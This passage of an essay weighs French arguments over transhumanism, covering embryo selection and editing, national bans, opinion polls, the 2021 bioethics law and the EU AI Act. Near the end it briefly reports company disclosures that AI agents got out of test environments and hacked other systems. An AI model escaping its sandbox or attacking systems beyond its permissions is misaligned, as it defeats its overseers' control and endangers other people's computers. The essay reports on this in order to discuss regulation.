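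In the 2018 debate, which Gènéthique summarised, Alexandre distinguished rejecting diseased embryos from choosing the best ones. Testart answered that embryo selection does both, and that it is far more eugenic than abortion because many embryos are available outside the body. A couple with ten embryos can rank them, which is impossible when deciding whether to abort a single fetus.

Testart also argues on ecological grounds that humanity is reaching the planet's limits, so a country that falls behind in a race towards them may be more likely to survive. This reverses Alexandre's argument from competition, but it assumes that the race does lead towards those limits. Nobody has shown that a child from a selected embryo would use more of the planet's resources than any other child.

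Testart proposes a series of citizens' conventions, organised by the United Nations, that would set legally binding limits. France tried a non-binding national version in 2019 and 2020, when 150 citizens drawn by lot wrote proposals on climate policy. President Macron had promised to pass these on "without filter", but he dropped or weakened many of them. A world convention would depend even more on governments that had not agreed to obey it.

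Olivier Rey, a mathematician turned philosopher, doubts that there is much of a posthuman future to refuse. In *Le serpenteau transhumaniste* (2020), he calls immortality and mind uploading unserious, the result of applying computer engineers' ideas to living things. He argues that people have begun to doubt that innovation is progress, which makes them worse customers, so the promises made to them have to grow. In his view, it can therefore make sense for a company to support a project that will never work, if the project helps its business in the meantime.

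Rey argues that people will actually become dependent. He cites the health company Verily, a sister firm of Google, which announced in 2017 that it would follow 10,000 people for at least four years with a sensor watch and many tests. Rey may himself have trusted this announcement too much, since the study enrolled only about 2,500 people. He adds that if people came to rely on implants, whoever ran the system could end a protest by switching the implants off.

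Rey's best argument is that power includes the ability not to act. In his reading of Genesis, the ban on eating from one tree taught Adam and Eve this and deprived them of nothing, since they had plenty of other fruit. A reader can accept the argument without accepting Genesis, since a person who can stop drinking is freer than one who cannot. It is a direct answer to Alexandre's "we will go further because we can". But abstaining is harder for a country than for a person, because the country's rivals may not abstain.

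Jean-Marie Le Méné thinks the harm has already begun. He is president of the Fondation Jérôme Lejeune, which funds research on intellectual disability and opposes abortion. The title of his book, *Les Premières Victimes du transhumanisme* ("The First Victims of Transhumanism"), refers to fetuses with Down's syndrome. According to Gènéthique, he said in a 2017 debate with Alexandre that people who cannot yet create enhanced humans are already eliminating diminished ones. He objected above all to the sale of life, and he called the supposedly unavoidable future a paper tiger.

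Readers who do not think a fetus has the rights of a person will not count these as victims, although they may still dislike a market in embryos. Le Méné's confidence also conflicts with his own example. If Alexandre's figure of 97 per cent is right, the selection Le Méné condemns is nearly complete, and Le Méné admitted that he had no miracle solution and doubted that legislators would resist.

Not all Catholics refused the change. In *Écrasons l'infâme*, Pièces et main d'œuvre describes a lecture that Jean-Marc Moschetta, a drone researcher with a doctorate in theology, gave at a Dominican convent in Toulouse in February 2017. He argued that God had left creation unfinished and that people should help to complete it.

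### Why Ganascia became a target

In the same essay, Pièces et main d'œuvre uses a fable to explain why it distrusts moderates. Monkeys complain that industrialists are destroying their forest, and the industrialists complain that monkeys occupy it. A wise mediator proposes that the monkeys give up part of the forest and keep a reserve. The group thinks any compromise between people who want to replace the human species and people who want to keep it has the same result. It accuses ethics committees, whose opinions are not binding, of making decisions that others have already taken look considered. It also names the Fondation Sciences citoyennes, with which Testart was closely involved, as one of the bodies it expects to stage such compromises.

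*Le Jean-Gabriel illustré*, a pamphlet on the group's website, applies this reasoning to Ganascia. It calls him a lukewarm media technocrat who adjusts to surrounding opinion as a thermometer does to the temperature. It describes his work as *critique d'accompagnement*, criticism that accompanies what it criticises. The pamphlet's example is his 2022 book *Servitudes virtuelles*, whose cover shows a hammer breaking a smartphone. The writer thinks Ganascia borrowed the imagery of machine-breakers to lead readers gently back to ethics.

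The pamphlet's judgement of Ganascia is worth little. Its anonymous writer mocks his stomach and bow ties, reaches a verdict before buying any of his books, and leaves out that he spoke for the saboteurs at the mock trial. The objection to his position is more serious. He chaired the ethics committee of an organisation that employs AI researchers, and such a committee can hardly ask whether they should do their work at all, only how they should do it. He also believes that machines will never have a will of their own, which makes regulation look sufficient.

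But no partial measure can satisfy Pièces et main d'œuvre's position. The group would have to treat a law that bans gene-edited babies but lets laboratories edit embryos as one more accommodation, and France has since passed such a law.

### Demand, competition and bans

Alexandre argues that the change is inevitable because people will want the new techniques, countries that abstain will lose to those that adopt them, and bans will fail. His argument works only for techniques for which all three claims are true.

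There is some evidence of demand. The sociologist Déchaux (2018), in *L'hypothèse du "bébé sur mesure"*, thought it very likely that genomics would change how people have children. In a survey of 6,800 Americans, 38 per cent said that if they were already using IVF, they would probably test their embryos to improve a child's chance of entering a leading university. Times Higher Education's *College graduates more likely use gene editing technology* adds that 28 per cent would edit genes for the same purpose. *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement* found greater willingness in Singapore than in the United States. However, respondents were answering about a hypothetical service, and most parents do not use IVF.

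Many South Korean parents wanted sons and used ultrasound to select for them, and by 1990 about 116 boys were born for every 100 girls. The government had banned doctors from revealing a fetus's sex in 1987, but parents got round the ban. By 2007 the ratio had still fallen to about 106, close to the natural level. Scans were no harder to get, but parents' preference for sons had weakened as women gained education and paid work and old people relied less on sons for support. Demand for a technique can therefore fall even as the technique gets cheaper. The wish for clever children may last longer, but it too depends on how much a society rewards cleverness.

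Alexandre's example of competition was embryo editing in China. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and since March 2021 the country's criminal law has provided for up to seven years in prison for implanting an edited embryo. If Alexandre had been right about China's intentions, its government should have quietly encouraged He Jiankui's work.

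Other countries moved in the same direction. In March 2020 the French national ethics committee (CCNE) called for an international moratorium on heritable changes, and its *Avis 138* repeats that call. In October 2026 Gènéthique's *Le Japon instaure des sanctions en cas d'utilisation de l'édition du génome* reported a new Japanese law with penalties for using edited embryos to have children. By the end of 2025 no one else had announced such a birth. Agreement is not complete, though, and in November 2026 the Center for Genetics and Society listed a South African national dialogue on whether to allow the practice.

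In 2015 Alexandre predicted that techniques emerging by 2025 could bring down the ethical barriers, according to Gènéthique's *Designer babies between now and 2030*. The techniques did emerge, and in 2025 American doctors treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy made for his own mutation. But the therapy changed his liver cells, not the genes he might pass on, and the barrier against heritable editing remained.

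This is only moderate evidence against the premise, because China gave up very little by abstaining. He's edits were botched, and parents can avoid most inherited diseases by testing embryos. *Genetic modification of the human germ line* (2015) had already argued that the project had no future. A fair test needs a technique that gives an advantage, and sport has several. Rolf Ulrich and colleagues questioned athletes at the 2011 world athletics championships using a method that concealed individual answers, and estimated that about 44 per cent had doped in the previous year. Laboratory tests usually catch one or two per cent. Competition can badly weaken a ban on enhancement when the enhancement helps people win and is hard to detect.

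Alexandre claims that bans fail, partly because officials cannot see private decisions. In Gènéthique's *When convenience eugenics is within our grasp*, he points out that a woman early in pregnancy could have an abortion because of the child's eye colour, and the authorities would have no say. He is right that a law cannot easily police motives, but it can regulate clinics.

French experience with clinics abroad only partly fits Alexandre's prediction that bans would collapse. For years, single women and female couples went to Belgium or Spain for the assisted reproduction that France denied them, and in 2021 parliament legalized it for them. Other French couples were going abroad for surrogacy in the same years, but parliament kept that ban. It lifted the ban on assisted reproduction mainly because a majority of deputies had come to think it unjust.

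A third ban, on counting the chromosomes of IVF embryos, also held in court. Some fertility doctors want to test every embryo this way to avoid miscarriages, and the test would also reveal Down's syndrome. Parliament declined to allow it in 2021. Doctors then pursued it as a clinical trial, but on 25 November 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, confirmed that the trial was illegal. In Gènéthique's *Le Conseil d'Etat confirme l'illégalité d'un essai sur le DPI-A* (2026), a lawyer from Le Méné's foundation comments that research is not exempt from democracy.

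Alexandre could cite Britain in reply. British clinics may not choose embryos by predicted intelligence, but in December 2025 the *Guardian* reported that patients were using data protection law to obtain their embryos' genetic data and sending it to an American company for ranking. A month earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Preventive, a Californian company working on embryo editing, had considered doing it in the United Arab Emirates. Both reports fit his "transhumanist nomadism", though they also show that few people practise it so far.

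### What French institutions decided

Parliament's office for assessing science and technology heard both Alexandre and Ganascia before publishing its AI report in March 2017. The rapporteurs, Claude de Ganay and Dominique Gillot, put "demystified" in the title and treated the singularity as a fear to dispel rather than an event to prepare for. They warned against heavy legal constraints on research, preferred European or international rules to national ones, and proposed a national institute for the ethics of AI. They agreed with Ganascia about the singularity forecast, but their view of the danger of falling behind resembled Alexandre's.

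A year later the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani delivered a report on AI strategy that the prime minister had commissioned. He recommended concentrating on health, transport, the environment and defence, doubling the starting pay of public researchers and creating an ethics committee for digital technology. Macron promised 1.5 billion euros. Villani discussed jobs, biased algorithms and computers' energy use, but proposed no policy for a singularity or for enhancement. The government set up the ethics committee on a trial basis in 2019 and made it permanent in 2024.

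The CCNE opened a national consultation on bioethics in January 2018. More than 29,000 people took part online and 18,500 attended local debates, but most of the discussion was about assisted reproduction and the end of life, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Fin d'une consultation citoyenne dominée par les sujets sur l'AMP* reports. The committee's president, Jean-François Delfraissy, found broad support for certain values, including a refusal to trade in the human body (listed in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *États généraux de la bioéthique*). Le Méné's objection to selling life therefore seems to have secular support too. But Delfraissy warned that these were the participants' views, not those of the French public as a whole. In *Affirmation d'une éthique à la française et divergences sociétales* he admits that the organisers had trouble reaching rural France and the poorer suburbs.

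The bioethics law followed on 2 August 2021. Besides opening assisted reproduction to all women, it let researchers edit the genes of human embryos in the laboratory, as long as the embryos are not implanted. It kept the 1994 ban on altering a person's genes to change their descendants. It also allowed the government to ban techniques that alter brain activity if they seriously endanger health. Enhancement alone is not grounds for such a ban, so this provision would not prevent a healthy person from getting a safe implant.

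Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Alertez les bébés* had described the bill as a rubber stamp for making the human species artificial. The group was right that parliament would permit transgenic embryos and artificial gametes in research. But the law also forbids transferring embryos from this research to a womb, which is the kind of red line Dorthe could not find in Alexandre's book.

The controversy had little visible effect on that line, which was a quarter of a century old. Deputies held hearings on neuroscience and artificial intelligence, according to the Assemblée nationale, and Ganascia spoke at one. The law now requires doctors to tell patients when they have used a learning algorithm. This fits his worry about doctors who merely carry out a machine's instructions, but it does not prove he inspired the requirement.

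The law comes up for revision every few years, which makes this subject at least a partial exception to Alexandre's complaint that French governments think a fortnight ahead. The next revision is under way. In *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* (2026), the CCNE presents the combination of committee, law and public debate as France's way of not leaving such choices to experts alone. About 20,000 people attended the 2026 events, and the CCNE has since published an opinion intended as a "compass" for the new law.

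### Thirteen per cent

The poll that Alexandre used against Besnier, in which 13 per cent of the French approved of raising children's IQ before birth, is hard to trace. Alexandre had already cited its Indian and Chinese figures, about three times as high, in his *Le Monde* column of 21 September 2015. Gènéthique's *Could human intelligence be genetically modified before long* summarises the column without naming the poll's sponsor, sample or wording. It also misstates the French result, reporting that very few French people responded negatively.

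Without those details, the comparison deserves almost no weight. If the pollster surveyed people online, for instance, the Indian sample in 2015 would have been mostly educated people in cities, who may well be keener on technology than other Indians.

In a better survey, in June 2014, the research centre CRÉDOC asked whether it would be desirable to give a man a robotic arm, or to graft electronic components onto the brain to improve its performance. CRÉDOC's *Homme augmenté* reports that the French favoured the arm and were warier about the brain grafts. A Catholic forum, the newspaper *La Croix* and the public broadcaster France Télévisions paid for the survey.

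Ten years later the polling firm BVA surveyed 3,500 adults in France and 1,800 each in Britain and Poland online, for a publicly funded research project. It reported the answers of registered voters, 3,138 of them in France. According to BVA Xsight's *Le politique et le vivant* (2024), BVA asked whether it was acceptable to use "new technologies (brain implants)" for two purposes. In France 78 per cent accepted them to repair the body after illness or a stroke, and 39 per cent to improve its performance. The figures were 85 and 54 per cent in Britain, and 84 and 67 per cent in Poland.

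The French are more reluctant than their neighbours, as Alexandre said, but two in five accept enhancement in principle. They also distinguish repair from enhancement more sharply than the British or the Poles do, although Alexandre expects that distinction to disappear. These results do not update his figure of 13 per cent, because accepting an implant in an adult is very different from altering a fetus.

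Tournay, Rouban and Chanvril (2024), in *Le conservatisme biologique*, attribute the French answers to a low tolerance for changing what people regard as natural. Catholicism is an unlikely explanation, since Poland is more Catholic and approved most. The paper's figures suggest another reason, distrust of drug companies. Only 46 per cent of the French trust these companies to check the quality of their medicines, compared with about two thirds of Poles and Britons. This distrust is closer to Rey's suspicion of the companies than to reverence for nature, and a government could reduce it by checking the companies properly.

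### Regulating machines from Brussels

No French law deals with the possibility that machines might escape control, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The act provisionally counts a model among these if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Makers of these models must test for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. In 2025 the European Commission approved a voluntary code of practice whose list of risks to assess includes loss of control, a fear that de Ganay and Gillot had wanted to demystify eight years earlier.

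The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate the models itself, restrict their sale in Europe and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the law has a serious gap, because a model can do damage before anyone sells it.

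Competition has weakened the Act without preventing it. In November 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in asking for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on general-purpose models, partly to protect young companies such as Mistral. The Act kept the binding rules. In 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, on high-risk uses of AI, after companies complained about the burden. Alexandre's premise about competition is much stronger for AI than for embryos, since a company or an army can use a better model immediately, whereas embryo selection takes a generation to produce results.

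### Evidence that would decide

The prediction that a technique will be adopted "sooner or later" cannot be proved wrong, because it sets no date. To test inevitability, researchers would have to choose a technique that is safe, wanted and useful, and compare its use in countries with different rules over perhaps twenty years. Alexandre would be right if about as many people used it in countries that had first banned it as in those that allowed it, whether by travelling or because parliament gave way and legalised it. If large differences lasted between countries of similar wealth, the law would have affected whether people used it.

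Ranking embryos by predicted intelligence is probably the best test of whether a national ban can work, because American companies sell the service and France forbids it. If it remained rare in America too, that would suggest weak demand and reveal little about bans. If it became common there while most French couples went without it rather than travel abroad, that would be evidence that a ban can work.

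For AI, the test would come if the European Commission restricted a profitable model. Its maker might change the model for everyone, which would suggest that one large market can set rules for others. If the Commission backed down because European firms were losing business, that would support Alexandre's position. The maker might also withdraw from Europe and sell the model elsewhere. Europeans could then still be affected by a model they had refused, since a system running in Texas can attack a computer in Lyon.
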